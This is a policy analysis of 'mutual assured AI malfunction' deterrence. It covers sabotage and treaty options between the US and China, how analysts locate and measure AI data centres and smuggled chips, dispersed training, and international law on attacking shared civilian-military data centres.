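Even a serious risk of war does not settle the matter, because an unrestrained race could also end in catastrophe. Delaney compares three outcomes: a conflict that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not attack. Let *w* be the chance that a policy of sabotage leads to nuclear war, *n* the value of the world after such a war, and *a* and *v* the chance of keeping superintelligence under control and the value of the future that follows. With the subscript 1 for a slowdown and 0 for a race, the policy is better than the race if

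(1 − *w*) × *a*₁ × *v*₁ + *w* × *n* > *a*₀ × *v*₀.

Suppose that a future shared with China would be as good as one dominated by the United States, and that nuclear war and losing control of AI both have a value of zero. If a slowdown raised the chance of keeping control from 40 to 60 per cent, the policy would be better as long as the risk of nuclear war stayed below one in three. If it raised that chance only to 42 per cent, the risk would have to stay below about 5 per cent. People who agree about escalation can therefore disagree about MAIM because they differ over how much a slowdown would improve safety. They may also differ over which of the two futures would be better.

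*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote for MIRI, rates four possible futures for the same kinds of danger:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then an agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
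| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the authors' judgements. The authors rate the risk of war higher under threats of sabotage than under light regulation, but the risk of losing control lower, so even these critics think sabotage would do some good. They still prefer a halt by a wide margin. Their low rating for the risk of war under a halt makes sense if most countries obey the agreement, but the table does not show how likely countries are to reach one, and the authors list difficulty of implementation among the halt's drawbacks.

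### Why there may be no good moment to attack

A government willing to risk war would still have to decide when to attack, and AI may advance in steps that each seem too small to justify one. Abecassis explains why even developers find it hard to say how far they have got, and a foreign government would have to judge this from a distance. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a ban on dangerous research abilities would affect ordinary products. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software, and further training or added tools can improve a model after they have tested it.

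Early in a project, there is little evidence that it is dangerous. Later the evidence improves, but the attack is less likely to work, because the rival may have copied its model, protected its machines or already pulled ahead. These invented numbers illustrate the problem:

| Time of attack | Chance that the project is a real threat, on the evidence so far | Chance that an attack would stop it | Chance of stopping a real threat |
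|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The middle is the best time to attack, but even then an attack may not be worthwhile. If the expected harm from attacking, including the risk of war, is a quarter of the harm that the attack could prevent, the chance of stopping a real danger has to exceed 25 per cent, and it never does. A rival that made the same calculation would not believe a threat to attack. If inspections could raise the early figure in the second column from 10 to 40 per cent, an early attack would have a 32 per cent chance of stopping a real danger, which is high enough to make the threat to attack credible.

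This is one reason MAIM's proponents want transparency, but it also gives the rival a reason to refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of an attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on the attacker seeing when the rival crosses a red line, which it cannot do without inspections. Threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI would avoid the problem, but he knows of no precedent, and states would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

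Proponents also deny that red lines have to be precise. In Delaney's example, nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. The example supports MAIM, but an aircraft that crosses a border can turn back within minutes, while a government that gave up an AI project might believe it was giving up its future security. A vague threat can discourage small provocations without stopping a government that believes this.

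The proposed red line of fully automated AI research comes very late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the problem in terms of "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the advance and respond within that time. If they take one month to notice and two more to respond, they have three months to spare when the breakout time is six months, but they are too late when it is six weeks. They also cannot count on a method working twice, and as each side improves its defences, the other could run out of ways to sabotage it.

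Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power that leading models require. Rivals could observe these more easily than research inside a laboratory and would have more time to respond. But such a line would prohibit much of what the leading companies are already building and delay some of AI's benefits. A government might give up automated AI research under threat because it sees the danger itself, but it would be much less willing to give up its largest data centres unless its rivals did the same.

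### Limits without the threat of attack

Negotiated limits are meant to solve the same problem by making restraint mutual. Scientists from China and Western countries jointly proposed several red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. Hendrycks and Khoja want to defend a similar line with threats. The scientists, however, were not speaking for their governments.

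An agreement has to survive the temptation to cheat. A study that RAND described in its newsletter treats the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear that the other will, although both would be better off slowing down. The study also considers what would happen if Washington and Beijing came to think that the risks of racing outweighed the advantage of being first. A simple version shows why this matters. Suppose that a country which races alone wins a prize worth *V* unless its AI causes a disaster that costs it *D*, and that the chance of disaster is *r*. If its rival keeps to the agreement, cheating pays only if

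*r* < *V* / (*V* + *D*).

If the disaster would be nine times as bad as the prize is good, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. Two governments that both believed the risk was higher than that would each prefer restraint, provided the other also held back. They would need to check on each other but not to threaten anyone. If either thought the risk was 2 per cent, it would want to cheat, and the agreement would need penalties. The case for enforcement therefore depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks AI is.

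Mazarr's strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", would begin with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Each country would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society to withstand cyberattacks and other misuse of AI. The two could cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr rejects only attacks meant to stop the other side from developing AI, and he wants each side to be able to retaliate if the other uses superintelligence to attack it.

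He does not expect promises to achieve much by themselves, because trust between the two countries is too low. He sees a pledge as a baseline for further steps to build confidence. The countries have to rely mainly on resilience, so that neither faces ruin if the other breaks its word. Because the strategy does not limit AI development, it offers little to people who think superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

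*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, goes further and proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight. It argues that if people will recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, rivals have an incentive to act before it, so developing the technology together would be safer. A shared programme would remove much of each side's fear about what the other was building. But it would also require rivals to agree on who controls the result, which may be harder than agreeing on a limit.

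An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Its members would share the benefits of safe AI, set up an emergency hotline, protect whistleblowers and meet at least once a year to review whether enforcement was adequate. Sharing the benefits matters most to countries without a leading AI industry, which would otherwise be accepting a permanent disadvantage. It also allows members to punish a country that cheats without using force, by excluding it from those benefits.

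### Force behind a treaty

The airstrikes on rogue data centres that Yudkowsky proposed in TIME in 2023 differed from MAIM in who would authorise them and why. They would enforce a moratorium that bound everyone, including the countries carrying out the strikes. He also wrote that nuclear-armed countries in the moratorium should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He accepted the escalation argument's main premise, that enforcement could lead to war, but thought superintelligence was worse.

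That conclusion follows if superintelligence would probably kill everyone regardless of who built it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone builds it with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. An agreement could then fail because a single country broke it. For the same reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says it is not enough for the United States and China to promise not to dominate each other. Both could keep that promise and still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, then lose control of it. People who fear war more than AI have much less reason to accept strikes, even against a clear violation.

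MIRI's later work puts more emphasis on making violations unlikely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to halt dangerous progress while keeping today's safe uses of AI available. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Abecassis has described it as a "defensive military coalition" and compared it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published in August 2025, Scher discussed both sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to violations.

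*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also considers ways to lengthen breakout time, so that members would have longer to respond before anyone used force. Countries could dismantle some data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete AI systems that could automate research, because a country with such a system could break out quickly even with little hardware. Verifying the deletion would be difficult, since a government could hide a copy.

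Hendrycks and Khoja agree with MIRI that an unenforced agreement would not be enough, but they expect it to fail sooner. They argue that wary rivals would probably refuse to halt development voluntarily unless they could reliably detect and stop violations. They would therefore have states threaten each other's projects first, and they expect the pressure to lead states to accept inspections and eventually a treaty. They present MAIM as a way to delay destabilising AI projects for some years until a more stable arrangement is ready. Critics who think the threats would start a war see no reason to expect this transition in time.

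A treaty would remove some of the dangers of an attack by a single state. Members would agree beforehand on what was forbidden, share evidence and explain publicly why they were acting, so the target would have less reason to mistake a strike for an invasion. This would help most against a small country that could not retaliate. But such a country might never have agreed to the limits, and could reasonably object to two superpowers enforcing rules they had written.

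Enforcement would be much harder if the United States or China broke the agreement. The other members would face nearly the same choice as under MAIM, with better evidence but against an opponent that still has nuclear weapons. They could start with sanctions, and losing trade with most of the world would hurt even a superpower. But sanctions can take years to work, and a country close to superintelligence might build it before then.

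## Whether the targets can be found and counted

An attacker, whether a coalition enforcing a treaty or a state acting alone, needs to know where the rival's machines are. The largest data centres are easy to find, and Epoch AI tracks dozens of them without its own spy satellites. But a data centre used to train a dangerous model may look exactly like one used to run a chatbot. An attack can also fail because the government missed a single site, even if it was right about every site on its list.

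### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute's researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and sometimes find one by chance while looking for another. Free satellite images, which are coarse but frequent, show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling equipment, most of which stands outdoors at a modern AI site because the chips give off so much heat.

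The researchers estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its dimensions, using specifications for hundreds of products. They multiply by the number of units and subtract an allowance for heat that doesn't come from computers. That leaves *P*, the power available for computing, and the number of chips is then

*n* = *P* / (*p* × *k*),

where *p* is the power of one chip and *k* allows for the rest of the server and the network. For a site with 100 megawatts, chips that draw one kilowatt each and a *k* of 1.74, the answer is about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, turns this into a range of about 41,000 to 80,000. A wrong guess about the type of chip adds to the error, and the researchers usually have to infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

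Permits and company statements narrow the range. For one large American site, Epoch AI had six sources that put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had only another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but it had tuned the model on the same figures, which weakens the test. It once estimated a Microsoft building at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building's size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling for another. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

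An intelligence service has better satellites and other sources, so it should do at least as well on location and size. But the method relies heavily on paperwork that American local governments publish online and many other governments do not. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the known Chinese systems as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they had too little information.

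### What the machines are doing

Images of a data center's roof reveal very little about what the chips inside are doing, because they need the same cooling whether they are training a model or serving customers. It can also be hard to tell who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use, and rental contracts for particular sites are often secret. An attacker trying to stop one company's project might know who owned every large data center in the country without knowing which of them the company was using.

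Power data helps a little in distinguishing training from ordinary service. A training run keeps its chips busy day and night, while demand from chatbot users falls when they sleep, so someone with access to the meter might notice a difference. The operator can blur it by running experiments during quiet hours. Some training also resembles ordinary service, because the model spends much of its time producing answers to practice problems, which another program then scores. Even a correct guess that a site is training a model doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do, since training a better video generator could draw as much power as training a better model for weapons research.

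The red line on recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose may be hard to monitor from outside. A recursion consists largely of finished models writing code and running experiments, so 100,000 artificial researchers could look much like a popular chatbot service.

### Whether the list is complete

Satellite images cannot show that a list of sites is complete. The only way to judge that is to compare the list with an independent total, for which Epoch AI uses its estimate of all AI chips sold. By this measure, its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The missing sites could therefore hold between 21 and 70 per cent of the total. The gap is partly deliberate because the researchers concentrate on large sites opened since 2024, but they warn that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together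 hold a significant amount.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 large American sites in November 2025. Together they had the computing performance of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15 per cent of all AI compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026 Epoch's database covered 86 sites with 44 per cent of the total, an average of about half a per cent each. An attacker could remove a noticeable share of the world's AI compute by disabling a dozen sites, but each further cut of that size would require disabling many more.

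Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This helps a regulator, who can deal with five companies, more than it helps an attacker, because one company's chips may sit in dozens of buildings.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known clusters put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. Both methods put the United States first, but China's share in the cluster count is about one and a half times its share in the customs-based estimate.

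Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Most do ordinary computing, and few could contribute much to training a leading model, but the count suggests roughly how many buildings could hold some accelerators without attracting attention. A rival of the United States would have good information about a very long list of sites. The list for China would be shorter, but its rivals would have less reason to trust it.

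Any list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same pace, a complete list will cover only half of it after nine months without updates.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Comparing a list of sites with the total number of chips only works if someone knows the total. Probably no one knows China's total, because many of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

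The estimate combines two approaches. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press reports, disappeared on the way to a legitimate buyer, and scales that number up to account for undetected smuggling. The other estimates how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips each of them sells. The first gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. These are reasonably close, but the two approaches may partly count the same chips, and the share of smuggling that is detected is largely guesswork. Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

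The 300,000 chips in the alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million legal and domestic chips. Adding the smuggled chips gives a national total of between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. The gap between the low and high totals is more than fifteen times the capacity of the Huawei data centre that Epoch AI measured. Even the legal purchases are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's purchases of A100s before the export controls of October 2022 at 197,789, but lists that figure among its least certain.

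Trade records sometimes show that chips are missing but not where they went. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Other chips arrive in very small lots. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that between July 2025 and January 2026 Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips bundled into much larger contracts.

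Fifty-six chips would not fill one modern cabinet, and nobody could train a leading model on them. Training one on smuggled chips would require putting many of them in a large building with a large power supply, and smuggling the chips does not make that building easier to hide. Smuggling therefore makes it harder to count a country's chips more than it makes it harder to find its biggest sites. This matters most to an attacker who wants to be sure that the rival has too little left to start again.

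Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China by renting them from foreign cloud providers. American export rules generally permit this, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. The smuggling estimate doesn't include these chips. The online post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling on what could be available, and the post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real amount. Even the lower figure is about as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered.

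A training run that worries the US government could be taking place on rented machines in a third country, and bombing them would bring that country into the dispute. If the machines belong to an American provider, the government could instead order the company to end the contract, which is far cheaper and safer than sabotage. It would only have to know who the customer really was, but a customer that expected to be cut off could use a front company.

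### Training one model at several sites

Even a developer with all its machines in its own country can train a model at several sites to avoid depending on one building. The difficulty is that, in the standard method, all the sites must exchange the changes they have calculated for the weights before any of them takes the next step. If the model has a trillion weights and each change takes up two bytes, every site has to send about 16 trillion bits per step. This takes 16 seconds over a connection that carries a trillion bits a second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds and the site can't do both at once, the run lasts almost twice as long. A connection ten times as fast cuts the pause to 1.6 seconds. Distance matters less, because light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five thousandths of a second.

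The sites can also exchange results less often. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of machines take hundreds of training steps independently before merging results. With eight groups, it matched the standard method while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, one exchange every 500 steps would add less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. However, the DiLoCo paper tested models with at most 400 million weights, and the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the result might not fully hold for models thousands of times larger.

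Large developers have trained single models across multiple sites for years. Google's technical report on Gemini describes training the largest version, Gemini Ultra, at multiple data centres in 2023 with the standard method. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same for GPT-4.5. Neither company published the number of chips or the distances between sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking large sites in different American states so they could work on the same model.

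Projects that train over the ordinary internet use many more locations but far less compute. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model with 10 billion weights across three continents in 2024. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. These projects show that scattered training works, but not yet at the scale a superpower would need to hide the training of a leading model. An attacker is more likely to face two to five large sites linked by private fibre.

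More sites do not always make an attacker less confident. Suppose that a rival has ten equal sites and that the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of finding and disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping the project then depends on how many sites the rival needs to finish it:

| Sites the rival needs | Sites the attacker must disable | Chance of stopping the project |
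|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least 6 | 85% |
| 3 | At least 8 | 38% |
| 2 | At least 9 | 15% |
| 1 | All 10 | 3% |

If everything were in one place, the chance would be 70 per cent. Spreading the machines out therefore leaves a rival that needs half of them worse off, since the attacker can miss a few and still succeed, though a rival that needs only a fifth is much safer. Dispersal protects a country with plenty of spare compute, which today describes the United States better than China.

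The attacker's failures may not be independent. If it has overlooked a whole category, such as rented capacity, it will miss several sites at once, and nothing it sees at the sites it hits will reveal the mistake. The 85 per cent in the top row is therefore too high, because the attacker can't count on missing only a few sites. The figures in the lower rows are too low, because successes would also cluster. If the attacker either succeeded at all ten sites or failed at all ten, the chance would be 70 per cent in every row. Surviving sites are useful together only if they still have fast connections or the developer has prepared a method such as DiLoCo.

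### The UAE's plan to disperse and dig in

Because of Iranian attacks, the United Arab Emirates has begun to redesign a 5-gigawatt AI campus that it is building with American companies, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (11 September 2026). The original plan was for a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Four of the six unnamed sources said that it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, and officials were considering air defences and putting some facilities underground. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', might go inside mountains.

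The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, would go ahead largely as planned with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review, which is consistent with the sources' account. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision, or how much money and time the changes would take. The expense and delay matter to the debate over MAIM because its defenders argue that a state that stops to protect its AI project will fall behind, but so far the evidence from the UAE is only a report of intentions.

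Spreading the campus out would not hide it. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, each would still have 500 megawatts, and getting every site below 100 megawatts would take more than 50 sites. The location did not stay secret for long either. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show where the first phase was being built, although the site was not publicly known.

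Underground sites are harder to measure than to find. A large project would leave traces on the surface because builders have to remove a great deal of rock, bring in power and get rid of heat. But an analyst could not count and compare buildings, and might not be able to tell how much of the space contained chips. Operators in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves, so the engineering is possible, but it may not be practical for a gigawatt of accelerators.

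### When there is little to see

All these methods detect hardware. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in his AI Frontiers essay that hardware may be the wrong thing to look for. MAIM's proponents emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, but Arnold says that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites cannot detect these.

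His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared in January 2025 and cost much less to develop than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The example partly supports him, because DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would draw only about 2.5 megawatts, so nobody would have picked out the site by its size. But the company had published a detailed report on the base model a month before R1 appeared. The officials seem to have missed public information, and a government could fix that more easily than it could find a secret algorithm.

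R1 also did not put China ahead. A better method lets a developer reach a given ability with less compute, but a rival with more compute can usually adopt the method and go further. Compute is therefore a fair guide to who is likely to lead. It is a poor guide to whether a developer has reached a particular level of ability, which is what states need to know under MAIM.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a powerful new type of model, leaving the United States to do nothing. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, since a government that thinks a missed breakthrough would be fatal will act on weak evidence. Like Abecassis, Arnold worries that a breakthrough could leave a rival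 too little time to respond.

Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many laboratories, some with several offices, which would stretch any spy agency. He counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models in 2025. But they may not all need the same attention. As long as leading models require enormous clusters, an agency can ignore most laboratories without access to one. Arnold's objection becomes much stronger if better methods remove that requirement.

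### What spies and agreements could add

Intelligence services do not have to rely on satellites. An informant in a laboratory, or access to its internal messages, could reveal what a cluster is for and how well its model performs. Hendrycks and his co-authors count on espionage for this reason. Espionage is also the best way to learn about algorithms, which satellites cannot see. Chinese developers disclose some of this information by publishing their models' weights, though these show what the developers finished some time ago, not what they are working on now.

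Arnold thinks China would find it easier to watch American projects than the reverse, because American laboratories have poor security and operate in an open society, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Buildings would also be easier to count in the United States, where many permits are online. If this is right, China would know more about its targets than the United States would, but would find it harder to disable its rival because the United States has more machines to spare.

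Spying has its own dangers. An agent with enough access to report on a model may also be able to steal it, so a government that discovers a spy cannot tell whether the rival wanted reassurance or a copy of the model. Each side would also have reason to plant false information. Arnold imagines China understating its progress to avoid sabotage, which would make any reassuring report less believable. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but he notes that botched missions still led to dangerous moments.

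Agreed transparency avoids some of this because nobody has to steal the information. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers, which would help show who is using rented capacity, and could tell each other what their largest clusters are for. Hendrycks and his co-authors also hope AI will eventually help verify such claims once development no longer needs so much hardware in one place. Arnold objects that these AI tools do not exist yet and may arrive after the dangerous threshold has passed. That is a fair criticism of relying on them, but it applies less to ordinary checks on large clusters, which could begin with existing methods.

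Making sure the list is complete would remain the hardest part. Two governments could exchange lists of sites and compare them with manufacturers' sales records, but the totals would match only if China's list included smuggled chips. Selling such chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so declaring them would not mean admitting to a crime under Chinese law. But it would show American prosecutors roughly how many chips had evaded export controls, and might help them trace the suppliers.

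## When civilian and military users share a data centre

International law has separate rules for when a state may use force against another and what it may attack once fighting has begun. A preventive attack on a rival's AI project would probably break the rules on when force is allowed, regardless of who was using the data centre.

### Whether a state may start

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but a rival does not commit an armed attack by training a powerful model.

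Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Their usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous model in a year leaves plenty of time for deliberation. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

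The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, describes a looser standard. The majority view is that a state may act at its last chance to defend itself effectively, but only if the other side is clearly committed to attacking. This fits the reasoning behind MAIM better, because a state that waited for its rival's superintelligence might have no chance left. But the attacker would still need evidence that the rival had decided to use its AI in an attack, and building the capability doesn't prove that. The fear that a developer will lose control of its system is an even weaker basis for self-defence, since nobody would have decided to attack.

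MAIM's threats could be unlawful even if nobody carries them out. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it in those circumstances would be. The lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder raise fewer legal objections. International law does not generally forbid spying, and on the usual view, cyber sabotage counts as force only if its scale and effects resemble those of a physical attack. Corrupting a training run would probably fall short of that, though it could still violate the victim's sovereignty.

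The Security Council could remove these doubts by authorising an attack, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. It could therefore authorise an attack on a small country's AI project, but hardly on an American or Chinese one. Members of a treaty like the one MIRI proposes might agree in advance to inspections and penalties. But a member that broke the treaty would probably withdraw its consent to any use of force, and a country that never joined would not have consented.

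### What counts as a military objective

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds both sides equally once fighting starts, whoever began the war. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, hostilities between two states are enough for this law to apply, so it would cover even a single strike on a data centre in peacetime.

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which an enemy may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. China, Russia, Ukraine,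 Bahrain and the UAE are parties to the protocol, while the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The same test binds all of them as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe they are obliged to. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also adopts it.

For a data centre, the important words are "use", which refers to the present, and "purpose", which refers to the future. According to Just Security, the first condition is fairly easy to meet. A building that stores military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations would meet it, but a contract between the owner and an army is not enough if the army's work happens elsewhere. The second condition is stricter because the attacker needs a concrete advantage, not just a possible one. Past use does not count. If a site has finished training a model and the armed forces now run that model elsewhere, destroying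 the site would offer no definite military advantage unless the site was still doing military work or would do so in future.

Commanders who are unsure whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. They don't need complete certainty, and how much doubt the law tolerates depends partly on the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Doubt would be common with data centres because overhead images cannot show whose software is running inside, so the attacker would need other intelligence about the particular building.

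### When only part of the building is military

Suppose a building holds 10,000 servers, of which 200 work for an army and the rest for hospitals, banks and shops. Under the view that the lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz called dominant in The Intercept (2026), the 200 servers can make the whole building a military objective. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, proposes assessing the building, the servers and the data separately. Separate assessment makes a practical difference only if the attacker can hit one part without the others, which is rarely possible with a bomb.

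Even when a data centre is a military objective, attacking it is lawful only if the attacker expects that civilian deaths, injuries and damage will not be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality. There is no formula for it, because nobody has agreed how many injured civilians a given advantage justifies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the other 9,800 servers belong in this comparison. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target and do not count the loss of its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does count them. Under both approaches, the attacker must count harm to the staff, the neighbours and nearby buildings. Under the ICRC's, the attacker needs a larger military advantage to justify the same strike and must also look for ways to spare the civilian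 servers, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army's access.

Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that an attack on a shared data centre may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, even if the army uses it, because an explosion cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on a passage in the *Tallinn Manual* about cyberattacks, in which the attacker could have used a more precise cyber weapon. This supports their case if a more precise method is available, but otherwise the ordinary rule of proportionality seems a better guide than an automatic prohibition. SMEX, a digital-rights group in the region, says data centres should not be lawful targets, which would protect them more than the two-part test does.

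An attacker must also take precautions, including warning civilians when circumstances permit. A warning could save the staff on site, but it would also give the developer time to copy its weights to another site. An attacker who wanted to destroy the weights would therefore claim that circumstances did not permit a warning. The staff would usually still be civilians, even if the building was a military objective. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises but does not answer the question of whether technicians who keep military systems running might lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

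The defender must also take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from attacks, and Moffet and Travers conclude that states should keep military and civilian data centres physically separate. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine how much danger civilians face in war. Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on South Korea's dedicated military data centre in 2017 left civilian services unaffected. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces computing power they could not get from state-owned sites alone. If complete separation isn't feasible, an army could at least keep its work out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. Separating military and civilian data centres would protect civilians but also remove most of the legal obstacles to bombing the military site, so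 a government has a selfish reason not to do it.

### Three hypothetical sites

These rules give different results for an armed force's own cluster, a commercial cloud with some military customers, and a company laboratory training a general-purpose model.

| Question | Military cluster | Commercial cloud | Commercial laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a lawful target in wartime, if the harm isn't excessive? | Yes | Only buildings in military use or certain to be | Probably not |
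| What evidence would the attacker need? | That the armed forces run the site | What the particular building does for them | That the model has a definite military purpose |
| Who might suffer besides staff and neighbours? | Few people | Everyone who depends on its services | Users of other services at the site |
| Does its work justify starting a war? | No | No | No |

A military cluster is clearly a target in wartime because of the work it does, but in peacetime a rival has no more right to attack it than to attack an army base. Targeting a commercial cloud requires much better intelligence, which could soon be out of date because operators can move a customer's work from one building to another.

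The laboratory matters most to MAIM, and an attack on it would be the hardest to justify. The attacker would have to argue that the model's purpose is military. The mere possibility of military use is not enough, just as airliners aren't military objectives simply because an army could one day requisition them. According to Just Security, future military use must be nearly certain. A government's announcement of a national project to achieve military supremacy through AI would provide much of the evidence needed, whereas a company's work on an office assistant would not.

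Some laboratories would be more exposed because they already have military customers. Just Security cites reports that American forces used Claude, a model from the commercial developer Anthropic, in the war with Iran. A site that runs or updates such a model for an army could become a military objective. The attacker would still have to show which building was doing that work, and the developer might be training its next model in a different one.

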